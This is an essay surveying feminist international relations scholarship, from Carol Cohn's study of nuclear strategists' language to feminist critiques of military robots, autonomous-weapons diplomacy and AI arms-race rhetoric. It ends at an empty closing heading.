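# Feminist international relations and the AI arms race

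## The founding works and Carol Cohn's fieldwork among nuclear strategists

Feminist international relations is a branch of the academic study of world politics. Its scholars ask how ideas about manliness and womanliness shape what governments count as strength, reason and security. Those who work on war and weapons call their part of the field feminist security studies, and they also ask whose safety counts. The field took shape in the late 1980s. Some of its scholars now write about the AI arms race, meaning both the claim that states, above all the United States and China, compete for a decisive lead in artificial intelligence and the rhetoric that presents AI this way. Most of their tools come from older work on armies, diplomacy and nuclear weapons.

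In this literature, gender refers to the social meanings that people attach to being a man or a woman, including the habit of ranking what they call masculine above what they call feminine. Cohn, Hill and Ruddick (2005), in *The Relevance of Gender for Eliminating Weapons of Mass Destruction*, illustrate the ranking with pairs of words: strong and weak, rational and irrational, active and passive, military and civilian. They argue that in American culture the first word of each pair sounds masculine and earns more respect, even where the subject has nothing to do with male or female bodies. For example, a treaty can seem soft and an air strike manly. A feminist reading of strategy can therefore apply even when no women are involved.

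In *Bananas, Beaches and Bases* (1989), the American political scientist Cynthia Enloe asked where the women were in tourism, diplomacy, farm work and military bases. One of her cases is the banana trade. *Feminism, The Global Struggle*, a review of the book on Marxists Internet Archive, summarizes her argument that the United Fruit Company and the US government both depended on certain ideas of gender to pursue profit and military advantage. Enloe also gave the field the term militarization, for the process by which people and institutions come to depend on military needs and values. A soldier's wife who arranges her life around the army's demands is part of this process, even though she never touches a weapon. The process also includes militarized masculinity, an ideal of manhood tied to force, toughness, control and the protection of others.

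J. Ann Tickner applied the argument to realism, the theory that treats world politics as a struggle for power among states with no authority above them. In 1988 she rewrote the six principles of Hans Morgenthau, its best-known post-war exponent. Morgenthau held that politics obeys objective laws rooted in human nature and that states pursue interest in the form of power. Tickner answered that his account of human nature described only the half that Western culture calls masculine, and that defining power as domination leaves out the power people gain by acting together. She called his account partial but did not reject it. Her book *Gender in International Relations* (1992) extended the criticism to realism's idea of the state as self-reliant and armed, which in her view turns one ideal of manhood into a universal model.

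### A year at the defence centre

Tickner worked from texts, while Carol Cohn spent time among the people who produced them. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987), published in *Signs*, describes her fieldwork. In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, doctrine and arms control. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who move between government, universities and think tanks and work out how to deter a nuclear war or fight one. Nearly all of them were men. Cohn then stayed for a year at the host university's centre on defence technology and arms control as a participant observer, a researcher who joins in the life of the group she studies. She attended lectures, argued with analysts and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

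Cohn opposed nuclear weapons when she arrived, and she was uncomfortable to find that she liked many of the men she studied. She first asked how they could think this way, but was soon asking the same question about herself.

Cohn divided the year into four stages. During the first, listening, she was struck most by the strategists' euphemisms. They called a bomb "clean" if it released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A strike on cities was a "countervalue attack", and the dead were "collateral damage". When President Reagan named the MX missile "the Peacekeeper", the analysts scoffed, but they called it a "damage limitation weapon", reasoning that a first strike with it would leave the Soviet Union few land-based missiles to fire back. One MX would carry ten warheads of 300 to 475 kilotons each, together equal to 250 to 400 Hiroshima bombs. The strategists also spoke of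 "surgically clean" strikes on weapons and command centres, though government estimates of the deaths from such a strike ranged from 2 million to 50 million.

Cohn also heard sexual imagery in the strategists' language. Lecturers discussed "penetration aids", devices that help a missile or bomber past enemy defences. One professor explained that the MX would go into the newest silos because nobody puts the nicest missile in a "crummy hole". Another described India's nuclear test as the loss of her virginity. An officer showing the group around a submarine asked whether they would like to "pat the missile". Some feminists had already argued that "missile envy" drove the arms race. Cohn thought this too simple, and she refused to infer the men's motives from their metaphors because the metaphors came from the wider culture. She was more interested in how the imagery helped people do this work.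 She read patting as a gesture of possession, but she noted that people also pat babies and dogs, so patting a missile makes it stop seeming lethal.

That reading is clever but hard to check, since another visitor might have heard ordinary barracks humour. The domestic vocabulary gives Cohn firmer evidence. Crew members called the missile compartment of a Trident submarine "the Christmas tree farm". Warheads rode on a "bus" and landed in a "footprint", and the president's annual memorandum on the stockpile was "the shopping list". Strategists also applied the language of human death to weapons. "Fratricide" meant that one American warhead had destroyed another, and "survivability" was a property of missiles. These patterns are visible in the usage itself, without any theory of the unconscious.

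In the second stage Cohn learned to speak the language, and she enjoyed it. Submarine-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs) were "slick'ems" and ground-launched ones were "glick'ems". Nearly everyone she watched enjoyed such words, hawks and doves, men and women. The more she talked this way, the less nuclear war frightened her, partly because the words gave her distance from it and partly because fluency felt like control over a technology that nobody really controls. But she also noticed whose point of view the words reflected. She compared a general's remark about keeping up communications in a "nuclear environment" with a passage, drawn from survivors' memories, about black and faceless figures coming out of the dust. Both concern the aftermath of a nuclear attack, but the general's version is useful only to somebody who means to go on fighting.

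Cohn coined the term "technostrategic language" for this expert speech. Its strategic concepts come from weapons technology and from related methods such as mathematical modelling, systems analysis and game theory.

In the third stage, dialogue, Cohn first tried asking her questions in ordinary English, such as why the United States also needed bombers and land-based missiles when its submarines were already safe from attack. The men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to terms like "escalation dominance" and "preemptive strikes", long, detailed conversations followed, but she found she could no longer say what she thought. The nearest usable term for "peace" was "strategic stability", which referred to a balance in the numbers and types of weapons. Anyone who said "peace" instead came across as a soft-headed activist.

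In the fourth stage, Cohn was terrified by how she herself was changing. She might spend a day or two on a new military justification for a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and then realize that she had forgotten the people such weapons would burn. Or she would work out, with some pride, what two rival arms-control proposals both assumed, and then remember that she had known it before she arrived. One analyst had advised her to learn the technical terms and decide later whether they were relevant. Cohn came to think this advice was mistaken, because learning the language changes the person who will decide.

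### What the arithmetic counts

Cohn did not think it would help much if strategists used blunter words. An analyst who had to say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" would still be describing a model in which calm, well-informed opponents exchange carefully measured strikes. She finally made sense of the model by asking what its reference point was, meaning the thing whose gains and losses a theory counts.

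Cohn's example came from an article by the columnist Charles Krauthammer in the *New Republic* in January 1985. He imagined that both superpowers had kept only single-warhead missiles and built no missile defences. Since it takes roughly two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo, he reasoned, a first strike disarms the attacker, and "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed".

If each country has 1,000 such missiles and one country fires all of its own, at two warheads per silo, it destroys 500. The attacker now has no missiles and the victim has 500, so the attacker has lost. But 1,000 nuclear bombs, each perhaps ten to a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, have exploded on the victim's territory, while the attacker's is untouched.

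Cohn also pointed to the opposite case, in which one missile carries ten warheads and can in theory destroy five silos. Her point is clearest when the two cases are compared with the same 1,000 warheads in each.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 100 |
| Warheads that explode on the other country | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Enemy silos destroyed | 500 | 500 |
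| Attacker's balance, in missiles | 500 worse | 400 better |
| Verdict in strategic theory | No incentive to strike first | Incentive to strike first |

The second row is the one that matters to the people underneath, and it stays the same while the verdict changes. That can only happen if the calculation counts weapons and leaves people out. As Cohn claims, the reference point in technostrategic language is the weapons themselves.

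A strategist has a decent answer to this. The sum has a narrow job, which is to find out whether either side could gain an advantage by shooting first, and the reason for wanting the answer to be no is to keep people alive. The men Cohn knew would have said something similar. They did not regard questions about human life as invalid, she reported, only as separate and outside their expertise. Her complaint was that nobody brought the separate questions back in, because talk about weapons had become almost the only respectable way to talk about security. (Later researchers have put her questions to texts about military AI.)

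### "I felt like a woman"

The 1987 article deals more with language than with how gender keeps people in line. Cohn took up the second subject in a 1993 chapter, "Wars, Wimps, and Women". Cohn and colleagues retold its best-known story in 2005. A physicist was working with several colleagues on a model of nuclear attacks against enemy weapons. They reran one attack with slightly different assumptions, and the number of immediate deaths fell from 36 million to 30 million. Everyone nodded and said it was great that the number was only 30 million. Then the physicist realized what they were saying and blurted out: only 30 million human beings, killed instantly? The room went silent and nobody looked at him. "I felt like a woman," he told Cohn, adding that he was careful never to do it again.

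Cohn argues that he had broken two codes at once. Strategists do not talk about bodies, so he had been unprofessional. He had also been impulsive, emotional and concerned with fragile people, all of which fall on the feminine side of the ranking, so he had lost standing as a man. Borrowing the strategists' own vocabulary, Cohn and colleagues call the threat of that loss a "preemptive deterrent" to certain thoughts. On this account, hiring women would not be enough to solve the problem, since a woman in that room would have the same reason to keep quiet.

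This is one man's memory of one meeting, and his colleagues may have fallen silent out of shame. Still, he, not Cohn, made the link to gender, which makes his story better evidence than the missile-patting. The story also slightly corrects Cohn's earlier article, in which she wrote that a language built for weapons offers no way to talk about human death. The purpose of the modellers' exercise was to count deaths, but the group had no place for a person who reacted to the number.

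Cohn and colleagues also argue that the same ranking affects what governments do. At a meeting Cohn attended in 1990, a participant asked whether President George H. W. Bush had "the stones for war". Cohn and colleagues write that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American leaders and most of the media treated UN weapons inspections as feeble, although the inspections had worked. The evidence here is thinner, because it shows that this kind of talk accompanied the decision to invade but doesn't show whether it influenced the decision. The invasion also had many other causes.

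### How much weight the study can bear

Cohn studied one centre, in one country, for about a year, and relied mainly on her own observations. She had no comparison group of other professionals who speak abstractly about death, such as surgeons or insurance actuaries, so it is hard to know how much of what she saw is specific to nuclear strategy and how much is common to expertise of any kind. In *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, lecture notes for a course on nuclear politics, Musgrave calls the article one person's experience of one sliver of nuclear life, and an American article about Americans. Musgrave notes that priests in Russia bless nuclear weapons, so the talk there may sound quite different.

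Musgrave also offers a rival explanation, that the wish to belong to a powerful group changes people and the language follows. In this account, people could speak however they liked, but they would be out of the club, "and the club is great". Cohn's evidence does not settle which explanation is right. Her failed experiment with plain English fits Musgrave's at least as well as her own, and so do her details about the workshop's comforts and its lecturers' stories about Kennedy and Kissinger. Musgrave suspects that campaigners against nuclear weapons develop their own jargon for similar reasons.

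Cohn herself raises a deeper difficulty by describing the role of strategists' language in two ways. In her abstract for the working-paper version of *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, she wrote that the language "both reflects and shapes" American nuclear strategy. But near the end of the *Signs* article, she suggests that it more often works as a gloss over decisions people made for other reasons. Both claims can be partly true. If the second is mostly right, though, even a perfect account of how strategists talk would explain how they live with the arsenal and defend it in public, but not why it exists. Cohn listed the actual role of technostrategic reasoning among the questions she still wanted to answer.

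Defenders of deterrence think Cohn missed the main point. In *Yes, You Can Be a Feminist and Still Support Nuclear Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026), Alexis Schlotterback, an analyst at the pro-deterrence National Institute for Deterrence Studies, argues that preventing world wars is a feminist aim because women suffer most of the sexual violence in war, and that deterrence achieves it. Armies committed atrocities such as the Rape of Nanjing before nuclear weapons existed, Schlotterback argues, and fear of nuclear escalation has since kept small wars from growing into world wars. Schlotterback adds that Cohn offers no other account of how to avoid a nuclear war, and that feminist theory cannot explain why wars start when they do, since patriarchy exists in both peaceful and warlike states.

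The last objection is strong against anyone who says patriarchy is the cause of wars, and it is one reason Valerie Hudson and others turned to statistics on how much states differ in their treatment of women. It is weaker against Cohn, who was explaining how decent people manage to plan mass killing. The argument from the long peace is harder to weigh. Deterrence may well be the reason there has been no nuclear war since 1945, but there is no way to observe how those decades would have gone without nuclear weapons.

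Schlotterback is more convincing in disputing Cohn's picture of what strategists calculate, arguing that deterrence is a comparison of the risks two states are willing to run, not of their weapons. That seems right about deterrence as a whole. The threat to destroy a city deters only because the other government values the city, so people do enter the reasoning, as hostages. Cohn's claim about the reference point holds best for the narrower calculations she quoted, about who has more missiles left after an exchange.

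Deterrence scholars praise Cohn's article, which criticized them almost forty years ago, but their theory remains almost entirely rationalist, according to *Patriarchy and the Cult of Coercion* (2023), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. The post counted 2,081 citations of the article. Colleen Larkin, who studies nuclear strategy at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, describes a similar reception from within the field. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025), she argues that the article's lasting contribution is the idea that strategic language deserves study at all. Cohn opened the way for later research on how norms, symbols and metaphors shape ideas about weapons that hardly anyone has experience of using. But American scholars still tend to marginalize such work, and Larkin often struggles to justify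 her own.

Her essay is also a kind of second case. She first read Cohn as a student at Wellesley, treated the vocabulary as a dare, and mastered it. Years later, despite having read Cohn's warning, she caught herself growing impatient with outsiders who recoiled from the jargon. She is hardly an independent witness, since reading Cohn had taught her what to look for. Her sympathies have shifted too. She no longer wonders how policymakers can think this way, and she believes that the great majority of people in the field want to reduce nuclear dangers.

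Larkin's experience differs from Cohn's on one point. Cohn described the experts' conversation as closed to human concerns, but Larkin says the closest she has seen nuclear policy professionals come to a fistfight was over the morality of civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear exchange. Larkin still considers it an open question how the language distorts decisions and whether it might make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

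## Studies of robot design and the killer-robot debate

Cohn studied how people talked about missiles, and in the 2010s other feminist scholars began to ask similar questions about drones, robots and autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots. Much of this work is discourse analysis, a systematic reading of texts to find what their writers take for granted, rank or leave unsaid. Some scholars have analyzed the robots' bodies in the same way.

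### Feminine robots and broad-shouldered ones

In 2014 Mary Manjikian, a political scientist at Regent University in Virginia, published a study of how US military planners and technology developers described unmanned systems. She found that they were strengthening the traditional story of war, in which men protect women and children. She had considered that unmanned systems might instead weaken this story, which might please feminists, because machines would do the protecting and the attacker's body would no longer be on the battlefield. The planners and developers presented robots as subordinates, a new kind of nature for humans to dominate, and she reads this as making the robots feminine. They made "cyborg soldiers", meaning people with technological implants, seem hypermasculine.

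The wording doesn't give enough support for the step from subordinate to feminine. People also command dogs and tractors, and a reader who doesn't already accept the feminist account of ranking has little reason to see gender there. Some of Manjikian's smaller observations are easier to check. For example, current military writing prefers "warrior" to "soldier", and she argues that "warrior", though supposedly neutral, suggests a rescuer and somebody who needs rescuing. She also cites a Lebanese newspaper editor who, complaining about Israeli drones, called the Israelis and Americans cowards who send machines because they "don't want to fight us like real men", so people under a drone can see it as unmanly even when its operators see it as a sign of mastery.

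Heather Roff's *Gendering a Warbot* (2016) examined the Robotics Challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which invited teams to build robots for complex tasks in dangerous, damaged places designed for people. Roff studied the bodies, names and roles the teams gave their humanoid robots, and concluded that the teams had repeated old ideas about who fights. She predicted that militaries will treat masculine humanoids as the ideal warfighters and give feminine ones research or humanitarian work, which will undermine their own policies of including women.

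An engineer could answer that a robot needs legs and hands to use stairs and door handles. Those tasks don't obviously justify broad shoulders, though the motors and batteries may need the space. In an earlier blog post, Roff-Perkins, as she then signed herself, had described two military robots, DARPA's Atlas and the US Navy's SAFFiR, as tall, broad-shouldered and V-shaped. She admitted she could not say whether the designers had an ideal fighter in mind, but thought their robots would spread that image either way. SAFFiR is an awkward example of a warfighter because its job was to put out fires aboard ships.

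Manjikian interprets robots as feminine, while Roff interprets them as masculine. Both could be right, since Manjikian studies how planners write about robots and Roff studies the robots' bodies. But neither scholar explains how to tell whether a robot has no gender, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against either interpretation.

Lauren Wilcox (2013), in *Do Cyborgs Dream of Electric Femme-Bots?*, had raised a related difficulty with Roff's blog post, which she argued assumed a stable tie between masculinity and technology. Wilcox pointed to the description of drones as "guardian angels" that watch from above while soldiers sleep. This description turns the soldier from protector into protected, a position that many feminists associate with lower civic standing. Exoskeletons and "Iron Man" suits also blur the line between protector and protected, in her view, because they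 show how much of a fighting body people have to construct. Even a robot in high heels might help by making the rules for human women look absurd. Wilcox did not present any of this as a feminist victory, and she wanted attention to move from humanoid prototypes to the systems that armies already used, in which people, sensors, communications and weapons work together.

Current wars support Wilcox on that last point, since the machines that matter in them are mostly drones, which don't have humanlike bodies. Her claim that troops lose respect when a drone guards them is less secure, because a nickname isn't enough to establish it. Interviews or surveys could test it.

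### The male protector at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty among 128 countries on particular kinds of arms. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the CCW expert group's discussions in 2017 and 2018 mentioned the importance of including gender perspectives. In *A 'Male' Future?*, published in the *Amsterdam Law Forum*, Juliana Santos de Carvalho (2018) studied texts that participants in the CCW talks had produced about a pre-emptive ban, to examine how gender was already influencing the debate.

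Santos de Carvalho found that opponents of a ban attached gender stereotypes to the weapons and cast any nation willing to use them as a "male protector". Supporters of a ban criticized this picture only indirectly. She thought supporters should openly expose the masculine elements of their opponents' case.

The protector image is probably there, because states routinely justify weapons by promising to protect somebody. But campaigners for a ban also promise to protect civilians, so the image doesn't distinguish the two camps well. Pointing out the image also doesn't answer the argument that relies on it. If a government says that autonomous weapons would kill fewer bystanders, the claim is true or false regardless of the ideal of manhood it appeals to. Supporters may also have had a practical reason to be indirect. Cohn found that strategists stopped listening when she stopped using their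 vocabulary, and a diplomat who accuses other delegations of machismo might be ignored in the same way.

### WILPF's case for prohibition

Ray Acheson has taken the direct approach that Santos de Carvalho recommended. Acheson directs Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). WILPF is an antimilitarist organization that dates from 1915 and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

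In *Banning the bomb, smashing the patriarchy*, Acheson argues that the association of weapons with power is gendered and is one of the foremost obstacles to disarmament. If arms stand for manly strength, a government that gives them up looks weak. *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems* (Acheson, 2020) summarizes two papers that apply this argument to killer robots. They treat the weapons as the product of wider policies that make violence more abstract and human life less valued, so a ban on the weapons would be necessary but would not remove the cause. In a later statement, WILPF (2024) ties the weapons to "full spectrum dominance", the idea that a state can watch and control people anywhere at any time.

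Acheson (2025) writes in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* that an algorithm would lack the empathy or conscience that might hold a soldier back, and would never hesitate or challenge an order. Supporters of military AI agree that machines lack human emotions, but conclude that this would make them better at following the laws of war. Acheson replies that these laws require human judgement, such as reading a stranger's face or tone of voice to tell whether he is surrendering, and weighing lives against a military gain.

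Each side of this debate cites the emotions that support its case. Soldiers feel both mercy and vengefulness, and only evidence about actual conduct could show which matters more. Putting a human in charge doesn't guarantee empathy either. Cohn's physicist and his colleagues had stopped noticing 30 million deaths, even though they weren't using AI.

Acheson also argues that AI is too unreliable to be trusted with force, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of a perfect killing machine. This argument relies partly on a 2024 news report of a government trial in which AI summarized information worse than people did. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and faults that engineers may fix can't justify a permanent ban. The argument from empathy avoids this weakness because it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

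Acheson also argues that because drone operators sit thousands of miles from the people they attack and face no immediate retaliation, using force seems to carry little risk for the governments that own drones. Autonomous weapons would make force seem even less risky, and the harm would fall mostly on poorer countries that don't build them. A machine that kills unlawfully also can't be imprisoned. The software would sort people by traits such as sex, age and race. Acheson calls it gender-based violence to treat men of fighting age as militants because they are men, and says the practice revives the notion that men are violent and women need protection.

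### "Robots don't rape"

Some supporters of autonomous weapons make the feminist-sounding argument that machines would not commit rape. The argument recurred at the first CCW expert meeting in May 2014, according to a blog post from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The post credits the political scientist Charli Carpenter with drawing attention to it. Another PRIO post objects that lobbyists, vendors and manufacturers were using the argument to open new markets, borrowing the moral authority of activists who had fought hard to have wartime rape recognized as a fundamental violation of international law.

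WILPF replies that states and armed groups order sexual violence, and that anyone who can order a soldier to commit it could program a machine to do the same. In a submission on autonomous weapons, WILPF (2024) adds that war raises the risk of rape both during and after the fighting, so a weapon that makes war easier to start could increase sexual violence without committing any. A post on Duck of Minerva goes further, arguing that where states use sexualized torture in interrogation, it doesn't matter whether the torturer is human, and that a machine might carry out cruelties most people would refuse. It suggests that delegates overlooked this possibility either because few experts in disarmament law also know about sexual violence in conflict, or because the delegates were too optimistic about technology in general.

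This answers only part of the claim, because soldiers also rape without orders, and a machine would have no impulse to do so. But machines would reduce rape in this way only if they took over work that puts soldiers among civilians, such as searching houses or guarding prisoners. A drone that hits a fuel depot replaces a missile or a pilot, so using it would not prevent rape. WILPF's point about war becoming easier to start is therefore more important, but it also has the least direct evidence.

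### From killer robots to all military AI

The UN General Assembly had asked for views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, and WILPF's 2025 submission opposed all of it. Acheson objects to bias, the use of force, the loss of privacy, the energy and water that data centres consume, war profiteering and arms racing. Acheson calls governance "insufficient" against the profits and power at stake and asks for prohibition. A month later, in *Stopping Autonomous Violence at the UN and Beyond*, Acheson (2025) extended the demand to police use. Acheson wrote that the talks in Geneva had begun as a chance to ban autonomous weapons before they did harm, but that Israel was already using AI to target and kill Palestinians.

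Not all of Acheson's premises support a total ban. The argument about empathy concerns decisions to kill, but the submission also lists supply chains among the things that armies manage with AI, and scheduling a delivery of spare parts doesn't require empathy. The case for a total ban depends on WILPF's opposition to war as such. Somebody who thinks that states need armies could accept most of what Acheson says about targeting and still reject the ban.

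### Jones's objection

In *A Posthuman-Xenofeminist Analysis of the Discourse on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the feminist international lawyer Emily Jones (2018) argues that most people who write about autonomous weapons wrongly treat them as exceptional among inventions that can kill, since armed forces already delegate killing to many technologies, some nearly manual and some nearly automatic. WILPF has also treated them as exceptional. Reaching Critical Will's *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems* describes assigning killing to a technological creation as "especially cynically abhorrent". Jones also thinks that rules for military technology alone will miss much of the danger, because civilian and military AI are too closely linked to separate.

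Jones's approach is posthuman feminism, which holds that humans are not sharply separate from machines or the rest of nature, and that placing "man" above everything else has also helped to place men above women. Fleur Johns, a law professor in Sydney, gives examples from Jones's later book in a response on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Some soldiers fight on performance-enhancing drugs or wear devices that locate gunfire. Humans are nominally in control of the Patriot, an automated targeting system, but have little control in practice. Johns quotes a US Army engineering psychologist who said it was unreasonable to expect humans to supervise such a complex system reliably. A government such as Britain's can promise never to cross a line between human and machine control, but on Jones's account its forces crossed that line some time ago.

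Johns finds this persuasive but objects on philosophical grounds that a scholar who uses posthuman feminism as a tool for fixing regulation puts the human expert back in command, restoring the hierarchy the theory was meant to question. That seems a minor drawback if the result is a better treaty. Her second objection, which matters more in practice, is that Jones's search for new rules implies that law has been absent, when commercial law, private law and the NATO treaty already help companies such as Raytheon develop and sell these systems. Johns sees no need for lawyers to choose between trying to dismantle those legal supports and drafting new limits.

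A supporter of a ban might also say that law often draws a line across a continuum, as it does with speed limits. Jones's examples show how much killing would still be permitted if the law drew such a line for autonomous weapons, but they don't show that drawing one is impossible. WILPF has widened its focus from killer robots to all military AI, which partly addresses her criticism.

### The talks in November 2026

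The latest CCW conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on limiting machines' ability to kill without human control. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, and Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

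*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of negotiations, which was spent on individual words, from the side of the treaty's supporters. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. A group of experts will now report back in 2028.

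The open criticism of masculinity that Santos de Carvalho wanted probably would not have changed this result. Most governments already favoured a treaty, but the consensus rule let a minority block it without winning the argument. Military interest and the consensus rule explain the outcome well enough. Ideas about strength may still help explain why the opposing governments see their interests as they do, but conference records don't let researchers distinguish such ideas from ordinary calculations of advantage.

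Luke Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine on 6 July 2026, the first reported case of autonomous weapons being used against civilians. The drones were beyond their operators' control and steered by AI trained to find fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. ABC News reports that activists know of other strikes by such drones, but armies have not yet deployed them widely. Moffett adds that AI that helps people choose targets has so far been more controversial, and deadlier for civilians, than killer robots.

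Nobody could have learned from the shape of those drones, or from Russia's speeches in Geneva, that the drones would search for canisters or that one would miss. Acheson's warning about software that selects people by sex or race does not describe this attack either, since the drones were searching for objects. To explain the three deaths, an investigator would need the training data, the flight record and the orders of the people who launched the drones.

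## Studies of strategy documents and AI race rhetoric

Strategy documents are closer to policy decisions than conference statements are, because officials use them to explain why they are dropping one policy for another. Diplomats at a conference defend positions their governments already hold. The feminist study that comes closest to the AI race is about hacking. *Masculinist actionism* (Millar and Shires, 2024) examines how ideas about gender affected the United States' turn away from deterrence in its 2018 cyber strategy.

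### How deterrence came to look passive

Millar and Shires read the cyber strategy documents that the Defense Department, the National Security Council, Cyber Command and other US bodies produced between 2001 and 2021. They searched two blogs popular with specialists, *War on the Rocks* and *Lawfare*, for commentary on the 2018 change. They also used job advertisements, press reports and officials' biographies, but did not collect these systematically. Few of the official documents mention men or women, so Millar and Shires looked for ideas that earlier feminist work had tied to masculinity, such as the duty to protect the weak. The blogs helped because people write more bluntly there than in official documents.

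Millar and Shires found two ideals of manhood. The military ideal is the familiar tough protector. The "tech" ideal is a hacker or start-up founder who solves problems through technical skill, takes risks and has no patience with rules. Both ideals rank taking action above putting up with something, a preference they call "masculinist actionism".

During the Cold War, deterrence suited the military ideal because it rested on a threat of devastating retaliation. Strategists doubted that such a threat could work with computer attacks alone. Officials under President Obama therefore relied heavily on "deterrence by denial", which means making attacks fail by patching software, restricting access and restoring systems quickly. Officials who take this approach accept that some attacks will get through. Calling it deterrence invited a comparison with nuclear retaliation, which made it look feeble.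 Senator John McCain complained of a "weak cyber strategy". Vice-President Mike Pence later accused the Obama administration of choosing "silence and paralysis over strength and action".

Under the new concept of "persistent engagement", Cyber Command stays in constant low-level contact with adversaries. It hunts for them in American networks and quietly enters theirs, while trying not to provoke a larger conflict. Much of this work is technical and invisible, so it hardly fits the military ideal. Millar and Shires argue that the concept was acceptable because the tech ideal had by then widened what counted as action. Its supporters still used some military language, and the head of Cyber Command wrote of taking the fight to the enemy.

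Millar and Shires also explain why "active defense" failed as a proposal. In its boldest form, it would have let private companies hack back at their attackers. They argue that this suited the tech ideal but undercut the state's role as protector. Their theory is more convincing because it covers a failure as well as successes. But officials had simpler reasons for caution, since a company that hacked the wrong computer could break the law or start an international incident.

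Some of the readings are strained. Millar and Shires interpret commanders' complaints that cyber operators talked in "dolphin speak" as a comparison with squealing young women, but the commanders may have meant only that the operators were hard to understand. A senator's description of the United States as "a cheap date when it comes to cyber" is harder to read as innocent.

Millar and Shires claim that gender limited which replacements for the old approach seemed acceptable, not that it caused the change. Iranian attacks on American banks, the Chinese theft of government personnel records and Russian interference in the 2016 election had already convinced many officials that the old approach was failing. The claim is modest but difficult to test. A good test would need an option that officials believed would work but rejected because it looked passive.

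To extend the argument to AI, a researcher would have to make the same comparison over time. That would require AI strategies from before and after a change, a record of the slower or more cooperative options that officials considered, and evidence of why they rejected them. The researcher would also need internal documents from AI companies because, while Cyber Command runs its own operations, private firms build the leading AI models and largely set the pace.

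### What feminists have written about the race

The phrase "AI arms race" is itself disputed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that scholars tend to reject it for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but accept that there could be an arms race in its military uses. The phrase has spread nonetheless, with one count finding fewer than 300 Google results for it before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018.

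Kerry McInerney, who cites that count, published a study of the rhetoric in *Big Data & Society* in 2024. The study focuses more on race than gender and takes its theory from Asian American and Asian diaspora studies, though it borrows methods of reading from feminist scholars. In 2022 and 2023, McInerney collected articles through daily Google alerts for terms such as "AI arms race" and "China US AI competition", concentrating on American media.

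McInerney found that the coverage often treated the race as a clash between civilizations. This framing makes cooperation on AI look naive, because two peoples opposed by nature would have nothing to bargain about, unlike two governments that disagree about policy. McInerney calls the result "Yellow Techno-Peril", a new version of an old fear that Asians will overrun the West. She compares it with the American panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s, during which two men killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American. She also discusses the China Initiative of 2018 to 2022, a Justice Department programme to catch Chinese spies in American research institutions.

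The historical parallel is the best part of the argument, because it shows that this kind of talk can hurt people who have nothing to do with the rivalry. The sample is weaker, because an alert for "AI arms race" will turn up articles that describe one and so can't show how common the framing is. A critic of the Chinese government's censorship may also sound much like someone who distrusts Chinese people, so a reader has to judge each case separately.

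In a 2024 paper, Elise Stephenson and Isobel Barry, of the Australian National University's Global Institute for Women's Leadership, argue that instead of racing, governments should make AI development fairer, slower, more consensual and more collaborative. They also checked the national AI plans of countries that had adopted a feminist foreign policy or joined a related diplomatic group. Even among these countries, only Chile and the Netherlands mentioned gender in the plans that Stephenson and Barry could read. A government that wanted to go slower would also have to decide what to do if its rivals did not.

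The political scientist José Pérez (2026) examines manliness in the Trump administration's military policy in *Trump Remakes the Military by Recentering Masculinity within National Security*, an essay published in June 2026 that he describes as preliminary. He discusses the new name "Department of War", the dismissal of senior women officers, and a video that appears to show Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, bench-pressing 315 pounds. Pérez argues that such images make military strikes easier to justify, but he offers no evidence that they changed anybody's mind about a strike, and he doesn't discuss AI.

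Feminist scholars have written very little about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, as an object of international rivalry. Neda Atanasoski, a professor at the University of Maryland, addresses it in the talk *Feminist Approaches to AI in the Age of the 'New' Cold War*. She argues that people who call artificial general intelligence (AGI) a new Manhattan Project and people who see it as a new form of life both obscure the exploitation behind it. *The Gender Code* (2025) is more typical of recent work, since it examines how laws and international guidelines deal with the harm AI does to women. Nobody seems to have studied an AI laboratory the way Cohn studied the defence centre.

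### Cohn's questions and the Pentagon's AI strategy

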